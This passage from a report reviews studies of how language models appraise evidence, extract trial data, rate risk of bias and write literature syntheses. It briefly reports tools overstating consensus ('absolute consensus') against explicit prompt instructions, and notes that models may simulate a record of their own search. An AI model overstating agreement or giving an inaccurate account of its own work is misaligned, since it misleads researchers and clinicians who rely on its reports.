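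Human reviews are also a flawed benchmark. *Compliance of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in ophthalmology with the PRISMA statement* found that reviews in the field had reported limitations better since 2017 but still reported bias poorly, especially bias from missing or selectively reported results. In *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, Bastounis, Lagojda and Sheppard (2026) examined 188 published reviews whose authors disclosed using AI or other automation, mostly for writing. Only 42% referred to a protocol registered in advance, and many had weaknesses in methods or reporting. The study had no comparison group of reviews written without these tools, so the weaknesses may be unrelated to AI.

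### ChatGPT mentions quality more often than people do

The best direct comparison of people and models covers summaries of single papers, and it shows that models do not always leave out study quality. In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) collected 75 annotations, the short summaries in an annotated bibliography. A professor of public health, a recent master's graduate and three versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4 and 5) each annotated the same 15 papers.

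Two specialists in evidence synthesis then rated the annotations without being told who wrote them. To count as discussing quality and context, an annotation had to mention the study's methods or risk of bias and also relate its results to other research.

| | Assessor 1: ChatGPT | Assessor 1: humans | Assessor 2: ChatGPT | Assessor 2: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed quality and context | 73% | 27% | 80% | 10% |
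| No errors | 64% | 83% | 36% | 73% |
| More than one error | 18% | 3% | 44% | 7% |

The first row measures only whether an annotation discussed quality. An annotation got credit even if what it said was wrong, and the assessors recorded the mistake separately as an error. ChatGPT's annotations were far more likely to discuss quality but also more likely to contain errors, although for Assessor 1 the difference in errors narrowly missed statistical significance.

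In 6 of its 15 annotations, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" because the paper was a review without a systematic literature search. Colder Carras and colleagues agree that this was a weakness but say the correct term was publication bias. Their correction is debatable, since publication bias usually concerns studies that were never published, whereas someone writing a narrative review chooses among published ones. Still, "selection bias" has a specific meaning in clinical trials, and a reader could easily think the warning was about how patients entered a study. In a much clearer error, ChatGPT-5 described a paper on human papillomavirus when asked to annotate one on diagnosing jaw disorders.

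The sizes of these differences are uncertain. Assessor 2 correctly guessed the origin of 71 of the 75 annotations, so blinding largely failed for that assessor, and Assessor 1 had produced the ChatGPT-5 annotations. The two agreed only moderately on whether quality and context were present (kappa 0.46). The published comparison also pools ChatGPT-5 with two models from 2023. Human annotations were also shorter, averaging 90 words compared with 113, which may explain some of the omissions.

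### Can models judge the risk of bias?

Researchers can use RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomized trials, to compare a model's judgments with those of experienced reviewers. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, assess 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews twice each. They included RoB 2's decision rules in the prompt. For scoring, they merged "some concerns" with "high risk", so the model only had to separate low-risk trials from the rest.

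The model's judgments matched Cochrane's 74.5% of the time, averaged over the tool's five domains and both runs. Agreement was highest on how the trials measured their outcomes (87.9%) and lowest on randomization (62.1%).

An accuracy of about 75% is lower than the 79% a program would have achieved by always answering "low risk". Cochrane's reviewers gave that rating in 114 of the 145 judgments (five domains for each of 29 trials).

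Such a program would be useless because it would never find a problem. The model found 19 of the 31 problems in its first run and 17 in its second. It also raised concerns that Cochrane's reviewers did not share, 27 in the first run and 21 in the second. As a first screen, it would miss about two in five problems, and more than half of its warnings would be false alarms by Cochrane's standard.

Lai, Lin and Liu then examined all 74 disagreements. In 19, the model and the reviewers had extracted different facts from the paper, and in the other 55 they had extracted the same facts but drawn different conclusions. Better retrieval would therefore fix only about a quarter of them.

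#### How often do people disagree?

A risk-of-bias rating can differ from Cochrane's without being wrong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), three trained reviewers separately assessed 40 trials that Cochrane had already rated, then resolved their disagreements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rated the same trials on the full three-level scale.

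RoB 2 has two versions of the domain on departures from the intended treatment. One is for reviewers studying the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not they follow it, and the other is for those studying the effect of following it. Each version covered 20 trials.

| Domain | Claude's agreement with Cochrane | Human team's agreement with Cochrane | Agreement among the three reviewers (kappa) |
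|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 75% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Departures, effect of assignment | 57.5% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Departures, effect of following treatment | 50% | 95% | 0.54 |
| Missing outcome data | 70% | 85% | 0.87 |
| Outcome measurement | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.61 |
| Choice of reported result | 73.8% | 77.5% | 0.58 |

Across the six rows, Claude agreed with Cochrane 65% of the time on average, and the human team agreed with Cochrane 82% of the time. On outcome measurement, Claude matched Cochrane exactly as often as the human team did, but the human team and Cochrane had followed different rules. When patients rated their own symptoms and knew which treatment they had received, some Cochrane reviewers gave the trial credit because its staff did not know the treatment, while the human team gave it no credit.

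Randomization caused a similar dispute. In one Cochrane review, the reviewers assumed that an experienced team had concealed the treatment allocation properly and that the paper left out the details to save words. A model that marks such a trial down for not reporting concealment arguably applies the tool more strictly than Cochrane did. This may also explain some of o3-mini's poor score on randomization. In each run, nine of its eleven disagreements with Cochrane were cases where the model raised a concern and Cochrane did not.

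Other errors were clearly the model's own. Claude correctly extracted a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the randomization list with Excel's random-number function, but then answered that the paper gave no information about the randomization method. It also miscounted how many participants had finished a trial, which led to errors in its later answers about missing data.

Claude's real weakness was the domain on departures from treatment, where the human team agreed with Cochrane far more often than Claude did. RoB 2 breaks each domain into short factual questions and supplies an algorithm that turns the answers into a rating. When Huang and colleagues ran this algorithm on Claude's answers instead of letting the model choose the rating, agreement with the human team on the effect of following treatment rose from 55% to 95%. However, the team had rated 19 of those 20 trials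 high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would also have scored 95%. Using the algorithm is still sensible because it guarantees that the rating follows from the answers and lets a reviewer see which answer caused it.

Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for the reviewers, so a model could save time even if a person had to check every answer.

Two smaller tests gave worse results. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, ChatGPT with the best prompt matched 10 of 25 human ratings of overall risk, although it used an older Cochrane tool and was given only the methods sections. Sollini and colleagues built a custom version of ChatGPT with guidance documents on assessing non-randomized studies, and its ratings agreed with theirs 56% of the time (kappa 0.29).

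All such figures may be somewhat too high. In *Large language models for systematic reviews*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) examined 229 studies that tested models on reviewing tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the studies' researchers did not report fixing the test set before adjusting their prompts. The two RoB 2 studies were better than most in that both excluded the trials they had used to develop the prompt. But Cochrane publishes its judgments, so some of them could have been in a model's training data.

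### Where appraisal fails

Risk-of-bias tools cover a narrow set of flaws. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a broader test, in which four models filled in a 77-question form on each of 24 papers. The papers were about whether a virus similar to one that causes breast cancer in mice causes the disease in humans. Three experts from a panel of seven answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge, and a trainee clinician-scientist answered the rest.

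The researchers tested whether adding a model to the panel changed how much its members agreed. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano did not detectably change overall agreement, which is the basis for the title's claim. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash lowered agreement because those models were more lenient about whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The two Gemini models gave 8 and 10 out of 10 to a paper that only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, as if it had met nearly every criterion. A review built on such ratings would overstate the evidence even though it cited a real paper and described its contents correctly.

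The claim that the models match the experts is weaker for methods. In their written answers, the models often did not comment on sample size or name the country where the study took place, and they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information in a paper. But they also made many correct points that the experts had not, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted anything in the 75 answers the researchers checked by hand.

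The models also tended to list the same limitations, while each expert noticed different ones. Asking a second model may therefore add less than asking a second person. One recurring point was that preserved tissue samples can contain degraded genetic material, which makes a virus harder to detect. This is a fair comment, but it applies to nearly every study that uses such samples.

Internal contradictions were the hardest to find. The human evaluator had identified 13 places where a paper contradicted itself, for example by being inconsistent about which mice it had used. Given the complete papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the 13, and the other two models found none. Given only the passages, figures or tables that contained the contradiction, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. (Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results in this second test.)

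The researchers attribute the earlier failures to limits on how much text a model can handle at once. But all four models could accept at least 128,000 tokens, enough for the paper and the form. Isolating the passages also meant that the models no longer had to find them, which is most of the task, or answer dozens of other questions in the same response. A fairer test would supply the whole paper and ask only about contradictions.

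The human evaluator's list was also incomplete. Given full papers, GPT-5 found five contradictions that the evaluator had missed, but it also reported two that were not real. Gemini 2.5 Pro found three that the evaluator had missed and reported one that was not real. A sensible approach would be to have the models propose contradictions one section at a time and have a person check each one.

### Three sources of a limitation statement

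A limitation statement can come from the study itself, from a reader's analysis of its methods, or from the record of how the review found its studies. Each kind needs a different check. The table uses the study by Sollini and colleagues as an example. The third statement is invented to show how a review citing that study might word it.

| Source | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the authors | The study used a single review in one medical field | Find the statement in the paper |
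| Inferred from the methods | The human review set the standard, so the study can't show whether it was itself complete | Read the methods and judge the argument |
| The review's own search | "We searched only PubMed, and read four of nine papers as abstracts" | Look at the search log |

A review that only copies the limitations stated in papers leaves a lot out, because researchers often say little about the weaknesses of their own studies. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) cites a survey in which 27% of biomedical papers discussed no limitations, and suggests that researchers fear rejection if they admit serious ones. In the study's own collection of 2,700 machine-learning papers, the average paper stated six or seven limitations, and its peer reviewers, whose comments are public, raised another 10 to 12. A model that only repeated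 the stated limitations would therefore miss well over half of the combined list, although some of the reviewers' complaints may have been unfair.

Al Azher and colleagues built a system that distinguishes the limitations a paper states from those the system infers. One agent extracts the authors' own statements word for word. A second looks for unstated weaknesses, such as a sample too small to detect an effect, a third writes as a peer reviewer would, and a fourth can compare the paper with related work. A final agent merges the results and labels each limitation with its origin, such as "Author-stated" or "Inferred". In a review, these labels help readers avoid attributing the model's claims to the study's authors.

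To score the system, the researchers removed the authors' limitation sections from the papers and measured how much of the combined list the system recovered:

coverage = listed limitations matched by at least one generated limitation / all listed limitations

GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, covered 49.4% of the listed limitations with a single prompt, 57.9% with three agents and 64.9% with all four. The average paper's list had about 19 limitations, so the model covered roughly nine with a single prompt and twelve with all four agents.

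However, coverage does not penalize a system for producing extra statements, and a vague remark about generalizability could match a reviewer's more specific objection. The older and smaller Llama 3 8B scored 62.0% with one prompt, well above GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the measure may reward longer output. In the three-agent version of Llama, only 36.6% of the generated limitations matched anything on the list. The rest might be valid points that nobody had raised, or they might be wrong. Adding feedback from a judge model and a retry raised the matching share to 44.8% but lowered coverage from 66.5% to 53.8%.

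#### Why stock sentences don't help

Al Azher and colleagues observe that models given a single prompt often fall back on generic criticisms such as dataset bias. An extreme case is "more research is needed", which is true of almost any finding and so can't help a reader decide which findings to trust.

A useful description of a limitation identifies the result it affects and, where possible, the direction and size of the likely error. A sentence that would also fit in a review of another subject probably gives the reader no useful information. For the Swedish mammography trial, a review could report that the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. From this, a doctor knows not to promise patients fewer interval cancers, and a researcher knows that the next study must be larger.

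#### Limits of the search

Analyzing the papers included in a review cannot reveal which eligible papers the search missed. Sollini and colleagues also asked the models to find the 18 eligible papers themselves. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13, ChatGPT 9, Grok 8, Mistral 3 and DeepSeek 2. Claude replied that it had no access to PubMed, a limitation that a review should report. A review based on Gemini's list would have omitted five eligible studies.

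A review can list the databases searched, the search terms, the search date and the full texts that could not be opened, even though the model cannot count the papers it missed. Sollini and colleagues note that models do not keep a structured record of these details unless asked to, and even then may only simulate one. Ordinary software can log every query and failed download, so these details should come from that log rather than from the model's description of its own work.

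### Does the stated strength match the evidence?

A review can also fail by being too cautious. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tested whether models could tell how strongly a group of papers supported a conclusion. They assembled 16 small collections of papers on AI research topics, with 96 conclusions that people had checked and labelled. The label was "moderate" if the papers supported the conclusion directly (61 conclusions) and "weak" if the support was partial, indirect or narrow (35 conclusions).

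Under their rules, a limited scope did not by itself make a conclusion weak. For example, "Method A beat method B on this benchmark" could be rated moderate if the results showed exactly that, even if nobody had tried either method elsewhere.

The tested procedure, also called CalBrief, identifies what kind of evidence each paper provides, lists gaps in the evidence, and then applies fixed rules to choose a label, which can also be "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". It matched the human label for only 3 of the 96 conclusions. It downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions, including 21 to "insufficient evidence". Under its rules, a lack of broader evidence, such as tests in real use, counted as a reason to doubt claims that were only about the benchmark.

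Three models that gave their own judgment matched 64% to 69% of the labels. That was much better than CalBrief but hardly better than always answering "moderate", which would have matched 64%.

Fu and colleagues then used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to find out what had gone wrong. They scored each version with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. It averages the F1 scores for the two human labels, so it penalizes a program that uses only one of them.

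| Version | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Models choose between two labels | 0.530 |
| Models choose among four labels | 0.223 |
| Four labels, plus notes on gaps and scope | 0.219 |
| CalBrief's full procedure | 0.041 |

Most of the drop came from offering "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as options. Part of this is an artefact of the scoring, because the human labels included neither option, so choosing one was always marked wrong. When the researchers counted both as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.647, higher than the 0.555 it achieved when choosing between two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini showed no such gain. The notes on gaps, which listed weaknesses in the evidence, made almost no difference to how well the models judged its strength.

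The test is small, and two people independently labelled the strength of only 12 conclusions, though they agreed on all of them. It also covers AI research, where a benchmark result can be interesting in itself, whereas a clinical review usually has to answer a question about particular patients. Under GRADE, reviewers would be right to lower their certainty if the trials had studied different patients, even if every sentence about those trials was accurate. A model writing a clinical review therefore has to judge both how well the trials support their own findings and how well those findings answer the reader's question.

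## How well do models review a literature when given the papers?

A model has to extract the facts from papers before it can judge how strong the evidence is. In tests of extraction, models usually copy simple facts correctly but leave out many of the numbers that a meta-analysis needs. Tests of whole reviews are rarer. In the most complete one, three tools quoted 102 articles almost perfectly but often misjudged how much information those articles contained about the topic.

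### Copying facts from clinical trials

*What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested how well three models extract data from 58 randomized trials, taken from six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. The researchers extracted by hand the data each meta-analysis had used. In April 2025, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini, all now outdated, extract data from the same papers. The table shows recall, the share of the hand-extracted entries that the models also extracted. The ranges cover all three models and four ways of prompting them.

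| Type of field | Examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Study information | Authors, year, patients, eligibility criteria | 52–84% |
| Quality assessment | Randomization, concealment, blinding | 70–78% |
| Statistical results | Group sizes, means, effect sizes, confidence intervals | 21–76% |

Of about 22,000 errors, 87.8% were omissions and 10.3% were wrong values. The rest were vague entries and wrong units. In one case, a model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. In another, it gave the percentage of all participants who were male (10%) instead of the percentage in the treated group (5%).

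An omission, such as a missing confidence interval, is harder to spot in a written review than in a data form, where it leaves a blank cell.

The test's setup probably caused some of the omissions. The general prompt did not name the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, so it was unclear which of a trial's many numbers were needed. Prompts that named them raised recall by an average of 14.8%, while asking a model to check its own work raised it by only 1.8%. Li and colleagues also say that they did not cut any papers and that every paper fitted within 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), which is short for a full trial report. If the models received less than the full text, they could not have found everything.

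Even in the best case, a model missed about a quarter of the statistics. Li and colleagues therefore recommend light checks of study information, and that a person review every quality assessment and confirm each statistical result.

#### Thirty trial summaries

In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) found far fewer errors in a newsletter that summarizes new trials for doctors. A model writes each summary from the trial's abstract, and a doctor reviews it before publication. One person compared 30 summaries from September and October 2025 with their abstracts.

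| Domain | Summaries with an error |
|---|---|
| Comparator | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Sample size | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Primary outcome | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Patients, intervention, blinding, placebo | None |

These rates are low partly because the scoring ignored omissions. If a summary left out the sample size, the checker marked that item "not applicable" rather than wrong. None of the seven domains specifically covered effect size or its confidence interval, which were among the hardest items for the models in the other test. The sample is also small, and finding no errors in 30 summaries is compatible with a true error rate of about 10%.

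An earlier test of 96 *Trial Files* summaries did count omissions. When the prompt was "Summarize this abstract", only 44.8% of the summaries gave the correct sample size. A prompt that listed the required items raised this to 85.4%. The model was an older one, but the meta-analysis test also showed that models leave out less when the prompt specifies what to include.

### Do newer models extract more?

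*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Each model filled in 48 fields per study, 384 in all. Both were fully correct in 315 fields (82%), and most errors were missing details, such as a mean without its range.

Vivekanantha and colleagues also report that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields, or 95.1%. This must be a mistake, because their detailed results show both models correct in 315 fields and only one correct in 24, which makes 339 (88.3%). Each model alone was correct in about 85% of fields, so the second added only about three percentage points. In 28 fields both models gave incomplete answers, and these answers nearly always matched, so comparing them would not have revealed most of the gaps.

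Both newer models were correct in 86% of the outcome fields, but these fields contained counts, times and scores, not estimates of how much better one treatment was than another. The models had the most trouble with the details of the repeat operation, where both were correct in only 69% of fields.

Other studies also found that models did best on facts they could copy directly. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 43 psychology papers. Accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 91.3% and was generally higher for facts stated word for word than for those a reader had to infer. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, the older GPT-4o filled in 82% of background items without error but only 64% of outcome items.

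#### Results and limitations in a paper's own words

Models have the most trouble extracting information that has no fixed form. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) had 22 open-weight models extract information from 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The best models got the publication year right 97% of the time, but no model recovered more than 30% of the evaluation results or 25% of the limitations that the researchers had recorded.

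Some models were precise only because they extracted so little. In the most precise set of evaluation results, 92% of the items were correct, but the model had found only about 1% of the results available. Llama 3.3 70B found the most limitations, but it still missed three quarters of those recorded, and only 17% of the limitations it listed were correct.

These results come from one review topic and from open-weight models. Zabaleta and Lin also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but only on the simpler fields, so we don't know how well leading models would extract limitations.

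### Numbers in figures

Some papers report a result only in a chart, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation of their test. *PlotGround* (2026), a benchmark built from real scientific figures and their underlying data, warns that small errors in reading charts can pass unnoticed into later analyses.

*PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) reports that nine models scored between 79.1% and 96.0% at reading benchmark charts. The scoring accepted any number within 5% of the true value and did not check whether the model had attached it to the right label. A model that read 1.55 and 1.76 correctly for the Swedish mammography trial but swapped the two groups would have received full marks. Carstensen cautions that nobody has established the accuracy on biomedical figures and that users must check every value.

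### Can a meta-analysis survive these errors?

In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how data extraction errors affect a meta-analysis's result. They used a meta-analysis of intercropping (growing two crops together), which had found that intercropping uses land more efficiently when the crops' growing seasons overlap less. They had six open-weight models extract data from 90 of the 100 papers in that meta-analysis, then reran the analysis with each model's data.

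The best combination of model and method scored 0.577 out of 1 for extraction, on a measure that penalizes wrong, missing and unsupported entries. Given the whole paper and a single prompt, all six models got the direction of the effect right, and five of the six estimates were statistically significant.

Estimates of the effect's size were less reliable. The data that humans extracted from the same 90 papers gave a slope of 0.290 (95% confidence interval 0.166 to 0.413). Most of the estimates from the models' data were too large. The closest was 0.295, but its confidence interval included zero, so a researcher using that model would have concluded that the effect was uncertain.

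Leaving out ten of the 100 papers also changed the result, raising the slope by more than a third from about 0.211, even with perfect extraction from the other 90.

Lu and colleagues also tried two more elaborate systems, a two-step process and a team of agents, and both generally did worse than the single prompt. In one case the agents produced fifteen records for a paper that contained two. The two-step process sometimes lost context when it reduced a paper to tagged extracts. The research agents described earlier lost sources in a similar way when they passed notes to each other.

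### Finding 102 articles

To test a complete review, researchers need to know everything it should contain. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, knew this for the "Spanish plume" because Schultz had led a published review of it. The term originally meant a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one, a pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe, but researchers have used it inconsistently.

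The published review covered 102 articles that contained the exact phrase. Eighteen discussed the plume substantially and 84 mentioned it in passing. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find as many of these articles as they could. They then repeated the search with two coding agents, which work on the user's computer and can use its web browser. Each agent searched once without a library login and once with a login.

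| Tool | Articles found in open search | With library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | – |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | – |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. Together, the five tools named 57 of the 102 articles in the open search.

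The task was harder than an ordinary literature search because the phrase often appeared only in the body of an article. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. Many reviewers would also not need articles that mention the phrase only in passing. But the tools missed substantial articles too, finding only 4 to 12 of the 18 without a login.

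The login gave the agents access to subscription journals and also got them past some websites that block automated visitors, so the experiment can't separate these two effects. Blocking clearly mattered in at least one case. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles in the open search, even though all were free to read. The website did not block Codex, which found eight.

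In the open search, the tools were also more likely to miss older work. They found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so a review based on that search could present an old idea as new.

Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend giving a tool subscription access and checking its search record for websites that blocked it. They also advise researchers to do their own searches of databases and publishers' websites, and to look separately for older articles.

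### Accurate quotations, unreliable judgments

Next, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 PDFs to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to fill in a table with one row per article, including how the article used the term, a supporting quotation and its page number. A program then searched the PDFs for every quotation.

| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
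|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles recognized | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 (79%) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 65 of 84 (77%) |
| Quotations that were word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
| Word-for-word quotations on the stated page | 100 | 98 | 42 |

Recognizing all 18 substantial articles does not by itself show that a tool is accurate, because a tool that labelled every article substantial would also do so. Codex labelled 84 of the 102 articles substantial, and its agreement with the published review was barely better than chance (kappa 0.09). Claude Code agreed more closely with the review (kappa 0.34) but still labelled 52 articles substantial.

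Codex's quotations were perfect, so checking only the quotations would have found nothing wrong with its table. But a review built on that table would have greatly exaggerated how much researchers had written about the Spanish plume. It might also have treated a sentence from an article's introduction as evidence from a study of the plume.

The tools also made opposite kinds of mistakes. The published review's database recorded a trough ahead of a cold front in seven articles. Codex reported the trough in only one of these and in no other articles. NotebookLM reported it in six of them, but also in 33 articles where the database did not.

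Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every disagreement with their database as an error, but some may be differences of judgment, because a passing mention can be hard to distinguish from a substantial discussion. They scored only four of the 17 columns because the database had no matching information for the others.

They advise researchers to judge each article's importance themselves and to write detailed prompts. They did not test different prompts, but another study supports writing detailed ones. When Zabaleta and Lin added explicit rules for including and excluding papers to their screening prompt, the models' average score on titles and abstracts rose by 28.8%.

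### What two experts thought of the reviews

The same three tools then wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles on ten set themes. The prompt required a source and page for every claim and banned outside knowledge. It instructed the tools to say so when the articles did not establish an answer, and to describe something as consensus only if the articles demonstrated it.

Two meteorologists rated each synthesis without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A was Schultz, who led the published review. Reviewer B was an expert on severe storms who had not worked on that review. For each theme, they gave scores from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table shows the average scores for veracity and insight, and the average across all five criteria.

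| Reviewer and tool | Veracity | Insight | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| A: Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| A: Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| B: NotebookLM | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| B: Codex | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| B: Claude Code | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher on veracity than on insight, though Reviewer A's gap for Claude Code was only 0.1 points. The reviewers gave identical scores only 24% of the time, and Reviewer A's scores were almost a point higher on average. Reviewer A clearly preferred Claude Code, while Reviewer B found little difference between the tools.

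Reviewer B's low scores also lack a comparison. The reviewers saw no human-written synthesis alongside the other three, so we can't tell whether they would have found one more insightful.

#### Too much agreement

On the theme of where the literature agreed, all three tools answered more confidently than the articles justified, despite instructions in the prompt not to. One tool claimed "absolute consensus" in its synthesis.

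The question may have encouraged this, because a tool asked for areas of agreement will tend to supply some. Another possible explanation is the tools' trouble with passing mentions. If ten articles repeat a claim from one earlier study, a tool that treats them all as substantial will count eleven sources in agreement when only one provides evidence. The study did not test either explanation. Dropping the conditions on individual findings can also exaggerate agreement.

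This fault is serious because people read evidence syntheses to learn how much studies agree. It is also hard to catch by checking citations one at a time, because each article might support the sentence that cites it. Whether there is a consensus depends on how many independent studies there are and whether any disagree.

#### Do strict sourcing rules make reviews dull?

Reviewer B described one result as "just a summary without any insights." Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt for the lack of insight. It penalized unsupported statements but did not reward well-argued interpretation, so the safest approach was to summarize each article.

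This is plausible, and the developers of Ai2 Scholar QA met a similar problem when they restricted their system to quotations. But the study did not test a version with looser rules, and Reviewer A gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight with the same prompt, so strict sourcing does not necessarily prevent insight. The prompt allowed inferences that combined several articles if the tool labelled them, but it did not define the label, and both reviewers found the labels unclear. A better prompt might define an acceptable inference and ask for one under each theme.

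Citing more articles did not guarantee a better review either. Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 substantial ones. Codex cited 27, including 13 of the substantial ones, yet Reviewer B rated its synthesis slightly higher than Claude Code's.

### An error copied from the literature

In one synthesis, the tool repeated a mistake from the literature by describing the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles describe it that way, but in the original 1968 definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

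A citation check would miss this error because the cited article supports the sentence. To catch it, a reader has to know the original definition or notice that the articles contradict each other. This confusion was one of the published review's main findings, and the prompt even included an instruction to discuss the different uses of the term.

Other mistakes required expert knowledge to detect. One synthesis confused two terms, the abbreviation for a measure of how strongly the atmosphere resists storms and the name of a warm layer that can cause that resistance. Another described a "warm conveyor belt", a current of warm air, as bringing cooler air.

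The only two direct quotations in NotebookLM's synthesis had faulty references. One had the wrong page number. The other was not in the cited article but matched a sentence in a referee's comment on the article's manuscript. It is unclear how that sentence reached a tool that is supposed to answer only from the uploaded documents.

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that researchers should check claims and quotations against the sources, ignore how confident a tool sounds, and have an expert review the text. They also suggest asking for a table of quotations alongside any synthesis, because a program can check the table, whereas a person has to find the quotations in the prose.

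### Suggestions for future research

The last theme was what researchers should study next. Codex and Claude Code proposed several ideas close to those in the published review, such as settling on a definition and studying plumes that produce no storms. NotebookLM mostly repeated gaps already named in the articles. Only Claude Code separated the gaps stated in the articles from those it had inferred, which makes its list easier to check.

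The resemblance to the published review is weaker evidence than it seems. That review came out more than a year before the test, so the models could have learned its recommendations in training. Al Kalbani and colleagues kept the review out of the supplied documents but could not rule out that the models had been trained on it.

### How far do these results apply?

The study covered one topic, ran each tool once per task and relied on two reviewers. One of the reviewers had led the published review, so the answer key and half the ratings partly reflect the same person's views. Another run of the same tool might have produced a different synthesis, so the ranking of the tools deserves little weight.

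The tools used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, and the developers of all three have since released newer models. Better models may distinguish passing mentions from real discussions more reliably, but they still can't read articles that websites block.

#### Human summaries still win in a larger test

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared model summaries with human-written ones, which the Spanish plume study did not do. They tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five kinds of source: Chinese literary fiction, scientific papers rewritten as popular science, groups of news articles, videos of academic talks, and European Union laws. Three people rated each summary without knowing its origin and ranked the human-written summary against the five from models.

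The raters ranked the human summary above a model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the type of source. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers for coherence. When the models judged summaries other than their own, they ranked the human summary higher even more often than the raters did.

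These results conflict with some earlier comparisons, such as one in which scientists slightly preferred OpenScholar's longer answers to those of human experts. Liu and colleagues suggest that raters who give only an overall preference can favor smooth writing over content. That can't be the whole explanation, because their raters also preferred the human summaries overall. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness separately may have made the raters pay more attention to content before they ranked the summaries.

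When Liu and colleagues checked the popular-science summaries only against the source papers, human writers scored below the average model, but they scored above it when claims were also checked against outside sources. Human writers had more often added true background that was not in the paper, while models had more often added false claims. A strict check against the source counts both as errors, and a prompt that bans outside knowledge prevents both.

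The models also followed the source's order more closely and condensed it less than people did. This fits the complaint that the Spanish plume syntheses did little more than report the literature, since a useful review has to select and reorganize what it covers.

None of the five tasks was a scientific review, and the ratings differed by no more than about half a point. But the models' prose was smoother, less informative and less accurate, so good writing is not evidence that a review is complete.

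## What reaches the published literature, and whom does it affect?

Authors, referees and editors can all remove a model's errors before a paper appears. Two large audits from May 2026 found that all three miss some references to works that do not exist, which are among the easiest errors to check. These references are still rare, but they have multiplied since 2023. It is harder to find out how often published papers cite a real work for a wrong number, or whether any of these errors have affected patients.

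### Two audits of invented references

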